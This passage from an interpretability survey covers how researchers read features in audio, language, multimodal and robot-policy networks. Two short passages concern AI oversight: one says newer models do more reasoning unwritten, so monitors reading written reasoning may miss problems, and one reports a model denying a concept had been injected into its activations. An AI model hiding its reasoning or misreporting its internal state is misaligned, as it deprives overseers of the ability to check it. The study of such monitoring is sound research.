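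Better tools would probably help too. Reid used recorded clips and left it to future work to generate sounds that excite a neuron. The captioning model in *AudioSAE* could recognise a guitar but not a syllable. A model trained on speech sounds might recognise syllables better. Image researchers have also had more time. *Zoom In* proposed spending "thousands of hours" tracing neurons and their connections, while Reid knew of very little earlier work on the internals of audio models.

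Sound may also be inherently harder to interpret. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that audio is so dense that networks which generate it usually work on a compressed version. Aparin and colleagues tried one such compressor, EnCodec, but left it out of their main study because its activations didn't separate into enough sparse features. That result concerns how EnCodec stores sound, though, and Whisper's activations did separate.

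No study has varied labels, tools and effort one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes to the difference. People who judged image units from photographs scored around 80 percent, and the listeners in *LISE* did about as well, but the tasks were different and Wu and colleagues had designed their components to be easy to hear. A fairer comparison would give the same people similar tests on a network that recognises faces and one that recognises voices. Faces, like voices, vary gradually and in ways that few words describe, so people might find the units of a face network just as hard to name.

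## Networks that take in text

Text is easier to name than pictures or sound because it already consists of words. A passage that activates a feature for contracts often contains the word "contract", whereas someone looking at a photograph of a floppy ear has to supply the phrase "floppy ear". Text is also made of discrete tokens, while a pixel's brightness can vary by small amounts. A researcher can test a unit on each of the 50,257 tokens in the smallest GPT-2's vocabulary, but there are far too many possible patches of pixels to test them all.

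The biggest advantage of language models is that their output is in the same vocabulary as their input. A language model takes in tokens and puts out a probability for every token in that vocabulary, whereas an image classifier takes in colours and puts out class names. Anyone who can read a language model's input can therefore also read its output, so researchers can start interpreting the network from either end.

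Two tables connect this vocabulary to the model's internal numbers. The input table turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the output table turns the total into one score for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same table at both ends, while Llama 3.1 8B uses separate ones.

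### Reading a middle layer as words

Since every layer adds to one running total, a researcher can stop partway and apply the output table to the total so far. This is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The researcher takes the running total h at one layer and one position in the text, rescales it as the model would rescale its final total, and multiplies it by the output table W_U:

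$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(h)$$

The scores, or logits, convert to probabilities in the usual way, and the researcher reads off the top words.

Suppose a toy model can output only three tokens and has two numbers in its running total. Its output table gives "Paris" the weights (2, 0), "France" (0, 2) and "the" (1, 1). The prompt is "The capital of France is", and the total at a middle layer is (1, 2). Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are 2 for "Paris", 4 for "France" and 3 for "the", so "France" gets a probability of 67 percent. At a late layer, the total is (3, 1). The scores are now 6, 2 and 4, and "Paris" gets 87 percent. A researcher would conclude that the model represents the country first and the city later.

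According to *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens* in Oliver's Notes, the early layers of real models often give common words or words that fit the preceding ones, and the late layers usually give the token the model outputs. The method needs an output vocabulary that people can read, so it fails for robot policies that output motor commands.

The lens can also fail on text, because training fits the output table to the last layer only. Between layers, the model may rotate, shift or stretch its representations, as the documentation for *Tuned Lens* explains. In the toy model, a middle layer might already hold the late layer's (3, 1), but rotated a quarter turn to (−1, 3). The scores would then be −2, 6 and 2, and the lens would give "France" 98 percent even though the layer already contained the answer "Paris". The researcher would have no reason to suspect a mistake, since "France" is a plausible word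 to find there.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) calls the logit lens "often brittle". The tuned lens adds a translator for each layer, which multiplies the total by a table of weights and adds a fixed list of numbers. Training adjusts the translator until its predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In the toy example, it would learn to turn (−1, 3) back into (3, 1). On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more predictive and less biased than the logit lens. But because the translator is trained to match the final output, some of what the tuned lens shows at layer 10 may come from the translator rather than from the layer itself.

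The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the trained translator with a measurement. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including steps of reasoning that never appear in its output. The formula is

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)$$

J_ℓ is a table of how much each number in the final total changes, on average over a large collection of text, when each number at layer ℓ changes slightly. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* points out that if J_ℓ left h unchanged, the formula would be the same as the logit lens.

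Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations into clusters, measures a separate table for each, and combines the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers on one measure. The correct token ranked 11,184th at the first layer, and its rank reached single digits only at the last. However, the test fitted the lens on 30 and later 150 passages, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, and GPT-2 is a small, old model. The result is still a reason to check the lens on each new model before trusting it.

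### Naming a feature by its causes or its effects

A feature's direction lies in the same space as the running total, so a researcher can also multiply that direction by the output table to see which words the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with the usual one, which describes a feature from the passages that activate it. The paper also tested turning the feature up on 32 random prompts and recording which tokens' scores changed most.

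A feature can get different names depending on whether it is named for the passages that activate it or the words it promotes. One feature is active on sentences about business and finance, especially competition, but promotes words about war. Together, the passages and words suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The disagreement is possible because a sparse autoencoder stores two lists of numbers for each feature. The first determines which activations switch the feature on, and the second is what the feature adds to the autoencoder's copy of the layer's activations when it is on. Training rewards an accurate copy, and the two lists don't have to correspond to the same words for the copy to be accurate.

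To find out which descriptions of features are better, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested them against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output. For the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers turned up the feature while the model containing it wrote text, and did the same with two random features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

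Each method did better on the test that matched its evidence. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating passages passed the input test 85.6 percent of the time, against 71.2 percent for those based on the output table. For features of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, descriptions based on activating passages passed the output test 49.2 percent of the time, against 56.5 percent for those based on the output table. Even the higher score is modest, since guessing would give 33 percent. Combining the sources of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

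Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the promoted words were a more general version of the activating text. For another 23, as with the war feature, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. Liu, Li and colleagues found different meanings at input and output much more often, but much of the difference between the two results probably depends on whether a more general word counts as a different meaning.

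The output table can also help find inputs for features that seem never to activate. These "dead" features made up as much as 29 percent of some dictionaries for Gemma 2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked up the words that each dead feature promotes or suppresses, and built prompts from them. This activated 62 percent of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9.1 percent of those in the layers that feed into it. In most successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token. The features that activated had seemed dead only because the original text didn't contain the right input.

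However, the method works only for features that can be described with words in the vocabulary. A feature that marks the fifth position in a sentence, for example, might not promote any particular word, so its top words would be misleading.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used both tables to test where in a model single words make good names for features. They compared the list that switches a feature on with the input table, and the list the feature adds with the output table. A feature counted as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. "Freezer", "frozen" and "chilled" would be such a group.

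Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output tables. When its features were compared with the input table, the share counted as semantic was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The share based on the output table started near zero and rose to over 50 percent at the last layer. In Gemma 2, which uses one table for both input and output, both comparisons gave high shares at the two ends of the model and low shares in the middle. Liu and Deng set their thresholds by hand, so the percentages mean little on their own, but the pattern across layers changed little with other thresholds.

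Removing features provided another check on the names. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top word more than removing a non-semantic feature of matching size did. Removing the semantic feature typically changed the score by 0.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic feature.

This is direct evidence that an anchor helps most in nearby layers, but only for names that consist of a few related tokens. A feature in the middle layers can still be easy to describe from the passages that activate it, and CE-Bench scored those layers highest.

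### What single neurons mean

In 2023, single neurons in language models looked almost unreadable. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in one study of a small model, and that the GPT-2 study by Bills and colleagues found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the 2026 estimate for Qwen3-32B, only 2 to 4 percent of neurons are not yet understood, about 7 percent have two related functions, and the rest have one.

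The models are newer, but the tools have changed too. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds to the Titanic and also appeared to respond to unrelated passages, but in many of these the next word was "boat". The tool didn't reveal this because it showed only the text before the neuron's activation. The meanings of other neurons grew during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

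Shone and Dunlap focused on what neurons add to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by its activation, and the J-lens can turn this list into words. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

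The most detailed tests are in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then ran experiments on the strong activations that remained and wrote descriptions of them. A judge given only the description could tell passages that activate a neuron from random passages with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a random passage is rarely related to the neuron's subject.

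In the first of two harder tests, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with predictions based on the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that any replacement could have undone. In the second, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A model would be unlikely to write such text from a vague or wrong description.

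The finding that few neurons matter at a time may not extend to other models. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8 percent of neurons on each token, leaving one always-active expert untouched, and loss rose 2.9 percent. When inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 open models, the smallest Gemma 3 had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 percent. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders do not know whether the results apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

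Neurons are already useful for some practical tasks, such as detecting harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons generally do this better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Still, these results concern neurons whose inputs and outputs people can read. Cammarata similarly found that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in an image network, a version of Inception v1 with an improved design. These findings don't show that a neuron in a network for joint angles would be as easy to name, even if it also had only one function.

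### Turning activations into sentences

A list of top words can't express much grammar. For example, "doctor", "patient" and "blame" don't show who blames whom. Some newer methods therefore turn activations into whole sentences. One approach inserts the activations in place of a word in a prompt such as "The meaning of X is" and lets the model complete it. Another trains a separate model to write descriptions of activations.

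*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic wants to inspect activations more directly. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

A language model can write a plausible sentence about almost any input, so fluency is not evidence that a description is correct. Researchers have to test each description with interventions, as they would test a feature's name.

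Asking a model about its own activations is not a reliable way to learn what they contain. In a forum comment, Viswanath quotes the J-lens researchers as writing that their lens picks up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Viswanath used Anthropic's NLAs, a tool for putting activations into words, to read the part the lens misses in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Adding a concept to this part affected the model even when the model denied that anything had been added. A single comment is weak evidence, but the experiment would be easy to repeat.

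### Lending words to pictures and sound

Researchers can use words to label activations in image and audio networks if those activations share a space with representations of text. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the embeddings from both networks have the same length. Training on captioned images adjusts both networks until each image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. CLAP does the same for audio and text.

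A program can name a direction in this shared space by comparing it with the embeddings of many words and phrases and picking the closest one. Nobody has to look at any images, but the program always picks one, even when none fits.

This became a problem when researchers trained sparse autoencoders on such embeddings. Many features were active only for images or only for text, even though the embeddings of an image and its caption were similar. Text-based names for image-only features are unreliable. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to the training, which rewards accurate copies whether or not the two kinds of input share features. They therefore added a penalty:

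$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

Here z_i is the strength of feature i for an image and w_i is its strength for the matching caption. If both use feature 1 with a strength of 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. If the image uses feature 1 and the caption uses feature 2, each with a strength of 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Training favours sharing a feature because the penalty is smaller. Kaushik and colleagues also masked the same random selection of features for both inputs at each training step, so the image and caption could use only the same remaining features.

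They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features, with 32 active at a time, on CLIP embeddings of captioned images and CLAP embeddings of captioned music. To test whether features were shared, they classified each image or recording by finding the class name whose features were most similar to its own. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | With penalty and hiding | Original embeddings |
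|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 65.7 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 30.3 | 37.3 | 68.6 |
| Music genres | 37.6 | 67.2 | 71.0 |
| Instruments | 26.5 | 35.4 | 33.9 |

The new features did better on every test, but on ImageNet they still lost almost half of the original accuracy, which means many finer distinctions between classes disappeared.

Kaushik and colleagues also used the features to explain a classifier that detects blonde hair in photographs. With the ordinary autoencoder, the most important features included ones named "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With the new one, they mostly had names such as "blonde woman" and "young blonde". These names also suggest that the classifier relied partly on gender, a known problem with this collection of photographs.

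All of this requires images or recordings paired with matching text. CLIP and CLAP are trained on such pairs, and the penalty requires them too. Kaushik and colleagues expect that a few pairs would help even if most of the data had no captions, but they haven't tested this. For an image network that never learned from text, researchers can train a small adapter that converts its embeddings into CLIP's. Training the adapter requires only images, because CLIP has already learned from captions, but the adapter also brings in CLIP's biases.

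The text in the pairs also limits what the names can cover. People who caption a photograph of a dog on a beach usually mention the dog and the beach, but not the angle of the shadows or the texture of the sand. A network may use these last two details, but a shared space trained on such captions would link few words to them.

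## Robot policies that take in joint states and put out motor commands

A robot policy is a network that takes in a robot's sensor readings and puts out motor commands many times a second. Layers that receive joint angles are hard to read because people can't see what lists of joint angles have in common. The layers that produce motor commands pose a separate problem, even if the robot's only input is a camera, because their features don't promote words that a researcher could look up. In both cases, a researcher can still watch the robot move.

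### Units tuned to movement

The most detailed study of a network that takes in body signals comes from neuroscience. People sense the position of their limbs partly through muscle spindles, receptors that respond to a muscle's length and how fast it changes. In *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models*, Sandbrink, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) simulated a human arm tracing 20 letters in the air. They computed the length of 25 muscles, and how fast each length was changing, 66.7 times a second for 4.8 seconds, or about 16,000 numbers for each letter traced. They then trained networks of the same design either to name the letter or to track the hand's position.

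To find out what a unit responds to, Sandbrink and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts its activation from one property of the movement, such as direction, and tested the curve on new data. They scored the fit with R², which is 1 minus the fraction of variance the curve leaves unexplained. If a unit's activations at four moments are 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the curve predicts 2, 2, 6 and 6, then R² is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. They counted a unit as tuned to a property if R² was above 0.2. This threshold is low, since direction could leave almost 80 percent of the variation unexplained, but it is stricter than the 0.07 that one study of real neurons used.

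In the best eight-layer network trained on letters, many units in the first six layers were tuned to direction, but almost none in the last two were. The network trained on hand position had units tuned to position instead. Both networks received the same inputs, so the task determined much of what their units responded to.

Networks with random weights had about as many direction-tuned units as those trained on letters. This is likely because the simulated spindles are already tuned to direction, with a median R² of 0.58 for the part of the signal that follows muscle speed, and random mixtures of their signals keep some of that tuning. But training did make the units' preferred directions more evenly spread and more constant when the arm wrote in a different plane.

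The whole network named about 99 percent of letters correctly, but no single unit came close to identifying a letter, even in the last hidden layer. Looking at units one at a time would therefore miss what the network was trained to recognise. A unit that responds to an unnamed combination of muscles would also count as untuned.

### Policies that walk and run

The arm in that study moved passively, whereas a policy's commands change what it senses next. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to control a simulated rat with 38 independently controllable movements. The rat had four tasks, including jumping over gaps and tapping a ball twice, 0.8 seconds apart. The network received images from a camera on the rat's head as well as joint angles, touch and acceleration, so the study only partly tests proprioceptive input.

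Merel and colleagues compared the activity of whole layers with descriptions of the rat's behaviour. They sorted moments into 50 groups by how the rat was moving and averaged a layer's activity within each group. They then made one table of how similar the groups were in activity and another of how similar they were in movement. If a layer represents joint speeds, for example, groups with similar joint speeds should have similar activity, so the two tables should agree.

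The layers of the simulated rat's policy matched behaviour and posture better than the forces at the joints. Even the layers closest to the motor output had no strong explicit code for forces or for the details of movement. This is evidence that a policy's last layers are not readable in terms of its motor commands, though it comes from a single, fairly small network. In language models, by contrast, the output table explains features best in the last layers.

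Interventions gave clearer results. Fixing 64 of the 128 neurons in the final layer at their average values disrupted a spinning jump. Doing the same in an earlier module left the jump intact, but the rat sometimes missed its target. Merel and colleagues also replaced neurons' activity with activity recorded during a spin. This sometimes made the rat spin, and worked more reliably in layers closer to the motors. Anyone can recognise a spin in the animation, so people could interpret these effects by watching the rendered movement, even though the motor commands were unreadable.

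Walking policies without cameras are a cleaner test of this claim. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained such policies for legged robots. The humanoid's policy receives 50 numbers at each step, including joint angles, joint speeds and its own previous command. It receives no direct information about the ground, but it can infer some from how its feet land. Linear probes on the last layer before the output predicted the previous command with an R² of 0.97, the body's velocity with 0.76, the slope ahead with 0.66 and joint speeds with 0.50.

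Pan and colleagues had trained the network to make some of this information available, using an extra output that predicted the body's velocity, the next sensor readings and the shape of the ground. That training didn't directly adjust the last two hidden layers, so the probes' success there is still informative. The probes predicted the extra output's estimate of the slope with an R² of 0.93, better than they predicted the true slope.

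The extra output also lets researchers follow an estimate as it changes. In one recording, the robot's foot hit the first step of a staircase with a true slope of about 17 degrees. The estimate was 10 degrees at that moment, rose above 28 degrees within half a second, and later moved back towards the true value. This overshoot would have been hard to notice from the joint angles alone, but the researchers could see it because they had decided in advance that slope was worth predicting.

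Other recent work on walking policies reveals less about their layers. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), Yasui, Matsuki and Sato studied HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose policy takes in 17 numbers and puts out six torques. They sorted the runner's joint readings, rather than the policy's hidden activations, into groups. They chose the number of groups that made the next group most predictable, and found ten that recur in a fairly regular cycle. They conclude that the policy has internally acquired phases of running, but a running body repeats its postures whatever the layers represent. The follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), adds the policy's actions to the data and still describes visualising a policy's internal motion structure as challenging.

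*Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective rank of the Jacobian of legged-robot policies, roughly the number of independent directions that matter, at different points in the stride. The rank was related to how smoothly the robot moved, but it doesn't identify what the directions represent. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) describes a network in which one part encodes the robot's own state and another adjusts this code to suit the task. When the adjustments were switched off, the humanoid kept its balance and walked spontaneously. This shows what the state-encoding part does as a whole, but it doesn't show what the individual units do.

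The evidence on layers fed by joint states is thin. Researchers have shown that such layers represent physical quantities, and that changing these representations changes the policy's behaviour. Unlike studies of text and speech, none of these studies offers a dictionary of features that people have tried to name.

### Words left over from earlier training

Researchers have done more work on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and a written instruction. A VLA is typically trained first on pictures and text, then on recordings of robots. People can perceive most of its input, so it is mainly hard to read near the output. OpenVLA, for example, outputs each movement as seven tokens, each selecting one of 256 values for one part of the movement.

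Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, argue that the logit lens doesn't transfer to VLAs. A direction that promotes value 140 for the third part of a movement has no obvious name. We also learn little from the effect of a single command, since the robot must get many later steps right before it picks anything up.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) named neurons in the robot policies OpenVLA and π0-FAST by the words each neuron promotes. This was possible because the policies reuse only a few rare tokens for movements, and their output tables still contain all the ordinary words. Häon and colleagues counted a neuron as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. Such neurons were about as common in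 a robot policy as in the model it came from, even though the policy's training rewarded only movements.

They then tested whether neurons that promote words such as "slow" affect speed, by fixing the activations of 10 or 20 of them at a chosen value. In simulation, "fast" neurons produced about 28 percent more hand movement on average than "slow" ones. On a real UR5 arm, "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and "slow" neurons the slowest movements, while "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. Randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, and adding the word to the instruction worked less well than fixing the activations.

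The tests on the real arm had only ten attempts per condition. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, and the researchers compared them with what the steered policy would have done. They had also trained the policy on demonstrations at various speeds and heights, so steering the neurons may have selected a style it had already learned. One word can also cover different movements, and Häon and colleagues warn that a "slow" group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

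This approach requires a network with a vocabulary. The VLA π0.5 has a backbone that processes images and words, but a separate action expert produces its movements as continuous numbers and has no output vocabulary.

### Naming features by events

Jin and colleagues use moments in the robot's movement the way a study of text would use passages. A program first reduces the path of the robot's hand to keyframes, the smallest set of points for which straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the real path. If the hand moves straight down to a bowl, up and then across, the keyframes are roughly the start, the end and the two corners. Attempts at a task averaged about four to seven keyframes.

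The program then groups keyframes from different attempts at the same task into events. It compares the camera images around each keyframe, the position of the hand, the state of the gripper, and how far along the task is. Position alone can't distinguish some events, because the robot may grasp one object and release another in nearly the same place. The program drops groups that occur in fewer than half of the attempts. For OpenVLA, a vision-language model gives each remaining event a label, such as "approach" or "release".

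Each feature of a sparse autoencoder gets a score for how closely its activity follows keyframes in the robot's movement. A feature scores highly if it spikes or switches on or off at a keyframe, even if its activity is otherwise low. The keyframes depend only on the movement, so the autoencoder doesn't affect which moments count.

To test the features, Jin and colleagues switched them off one at a time while the robot worked. They replaced the activations h with

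$$h' = h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z)$$

where z is the list of feature strengths, z′ is the same list with one feature set to zero, and Dec turns a list of strengths back into activations. Suppose h is (1.0, 0.5) and the feature contributes (0.6, −0.3). Then h′ is (0.4, 0.8), and anything in h that the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place.

In OpenVLA's last layer, switching off one of the five features that best followed events lowered the success rate from 68.0 to 48.8 percent on average. Switching off a feature chosen for high average activity lowered it only to 63.5 percent, and switching off a random one had no effect. The method was less helpful in π0.5. Switching off single features in the backbone changed almost nothing, while switching off nearly any of the top features in the action expert reduced success to about zero, however the researchers had ranked them.

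A drop in success also isn't enough to tell what a feature stands for. Editing features selected for one task typically hurt other tasks just as much, so these features probably help the robot handle objects in general. Some edits had a more specific effect. Making one action-expert feature 1.5 times as strong made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher without causing any failures. Editing a second feature raised the bowl by an extra 6.1 cm, but that feature came from the random sample and wasn't selected using event scores.

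Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear, because their labels describe events rather than features. Their set of events also excludes anything that doesn't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

### Accurate copies that make the robot fail

Before testing single features, Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and checked whether the robot could still do its tasks. The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

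| Policy and layer | Variance explained (%) | Success without the copy (%) | Success with the copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 0.2 |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5 | 68.0 | 34.8 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6 | 96.8 | 95.8–97.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7 | 96.4 | 95.8–97.2 |

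The robot never succeeded with the copy at OpenVLA's layer 16, although that copy is the most accurate in the table. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the way OpenVLA selects its movements. If value 140 scores 5.00 and value 128, which means no movement, scores 4.98, an error of 0.03 is enough to make the robot stand still. The camera then shows the same scene and the policy makes the same mistake, so the robot stays stuck. Failed attempts did typically end with the robot almost motionless. In π0.5, whose movements are continuous, an equally small error would shift the movement slightly. Errors at layer 31 have the least opportunity to grow because it is the last layer before the output.

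However, continuous movements don't always protect a policy. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that π0.5's success depended heavily on how an autoencoder handled its planned movements. The policy's action expert plans 50 steps at a time and has separate activations for each. When the autoencoder worked on the average of all 50, it still explained over 95 percent of the variance, but success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent. The average no longer distinguishes reaching for an object from letting go of it. Another policy, SmolVLA, did equally well whether or not its autoencoder averaged the activations.

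Variance explained is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has captured what a policy needs. Loss recovered, a metric used to test language models' autoencoders, is also inadequate if it measures only the next output. A robot's small errors accumulate because each movement changes what it senses next, so researchers have to test the dictionary by letting the robot attempt the whole task.

### Replaying one task during another

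Grant and colleagues also asked whether a policy's activations represent a task, such as "put the soup in the basket", or a path to a particular place. This is hard to tell from single features, because the soup was usually in the same place during training. They therefore recorded a policy's activations while it successfully did task A. Then they gave it the scene and instruction for task B and, at every step, overwrote activations in its late layers with those from task A. In π0.5, these were layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the last two of its 18 layers.

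If the inserted activations represented the idea of the task, the policy might have adapted it to the new scene. If they represented a path, the arm should have moved as it did in task A, whatever was on the table. Grant and colleagues compared the resulting movement a with the usual movements for both tasks:

$$\Delta = \cos(a, a_A) - \cos(a, a_B)$$

Here cos is cosine similarity. If a movement has a cosine of 0.9 with task A's and 0.3 with task B's, Δ is 0.6 and the movement counts as following A. The analysis left out ties, meaning movements with Δ within 0.05 of zero.

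π0.5 followed task A's path 99.6 percent of the time in 1,968 episodes, and it completed task B in only 2.6 percent of them. Inserting a random direction of the same size had no such effect. For SmolVLA, the figure was 52.1 percent, so its movements resembled task B's almost as often as task A's. Grant and colleagues attribute the difference to SmolVLA's design, in which layers that consult images and words alternate with layers that process only movements. A third policy, X-VLA, scored 99.8 percent, but 60 percent of its steps were ties, so its result is weaker than it looks.

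They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. In all 26 attempts, inserting activations from stacking blocks made the arm stack blocks instead of putting away a toy. Inserting activations from putting away the toy while the arm was meant to stack blocks made it switch tasks in 18 of 26 attempts. Without the inserted activations, it never switched.

In the most telling test, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm after recording the activations. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the object's old position. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on air. If the activations stored a concept such as "the grey block", the arm should have gone to the block's new position, so Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations store coordinates in the robot's workspace. They link this to a known weakness of VLAs, which often fail when someone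 moves an object a few centimetres.

This is good evidence about the layers they overwrote, but weaker evidence about the whole policy. The last layers have to contain something close to the next movement, so inserting a recording there is not very different from replaying the commands. When π0.5 ran on its own activations, it did go to the moved object, so its earlier layers had located the object and updated the target. Grant and colleagues conclude that the part that processes images and words selects the goal, and the action expert turns it into coordinates. In four of the five VLAs, editing the activations at the instruction's position restored the right goal even when there was no instruction.

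### Features that hold several numbers

A position in space takes three numbers, but a feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder has only one, its strength. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) therefore gives each feature a small block of numbers, usually three. The copy of the activations is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

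where z_g is the block of numbers for feature g, and D_g is a table that turns them into activations. With blocks of one number, this is an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A larger block shows both how active a feature is and where it lies within a range of possible values. If activations trace a curve as a gripper opens, an ordinary autoencoder tends to cover the curve with several features, one for each stretch. A single block can hold all of it.

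The study used about 52 million activations from robot recordings. In layer 13 of the vision-language-action model MolmoAct2, one block is active on the tokens for the robot's joint state. Plotted in three dimensions, its values form curves along which the joint reading increases, and their position also depends on which joint the reading comes from. A joint angle can therefore remain readable well inside a network. A block in π0.5 follows the position of the hand in space. The policy receives the robot's state only as joint angles, so it must compute the hand's position by combining them, perhaps with the camera images.

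The researchers recognised these blocks by colouring the points by known joint readings and hand positions. This works only for quantities that researchers think to plot. The plot of hand positions also came from a single episode, so it doesn't show that the relation holds in general.

An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee successful behaviour, so the study also trains some dictionaries with a larger penalty for errors that would change the predicted action. These dictionaries explain less of the variance but preserve the policy's actions better.

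To test the features, the researchers used them to try to make MolmoAct2 reach for a different object from the one in its instruction. Near the motor output, changing one block reproduced 99.7 percent of the effect of swapping the activations completely, compared with 98.2 percent for one ordinary feature. At the camera image positions, ordinary autoencoders did better, with 97.3 percent against 84.6, though they needed 36 features instead of 20. These tests measured only the first predicted movements. In complete attempts, the researchers changed features at the noun in the instruction, such as "apple". The robot then put the other object in the basket in 93.3 percent of 60 attempts with blocks and 75.0 percent with ordinary features. The best evidence from complete attempts therefore concerns a word that people can read rather than a motor command.

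One block in π0.5 is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses sparse features to detect failures.) The researchers used the block to find recoveries in the training recordings, then trained a new policy that did not learn from those moments, which made up 1.38 percent of the training tokens. When someone closed the new policy's gripper before a grasp, it took at least four times as long to reopen, but the policy still completed all 20 ordinary attempts. The block is active mainly at camera-image positions, and the researchers identified it from recordings of their own robot, so people can name this feature by watching what the robot sees.

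## Networks that take in proteins, genes and molecules

Anyone can follow an animation of a robot arm, but a drawing of a folded protein makes sense mostly to biochemists, and even they usually can't tell from it what the protein does. Unlike roboticists, though, biologists have large databases in which experts have recorded what many thousands of proteins and genes do. Most names for features in biological networks come from these databases.

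### What the networks receive

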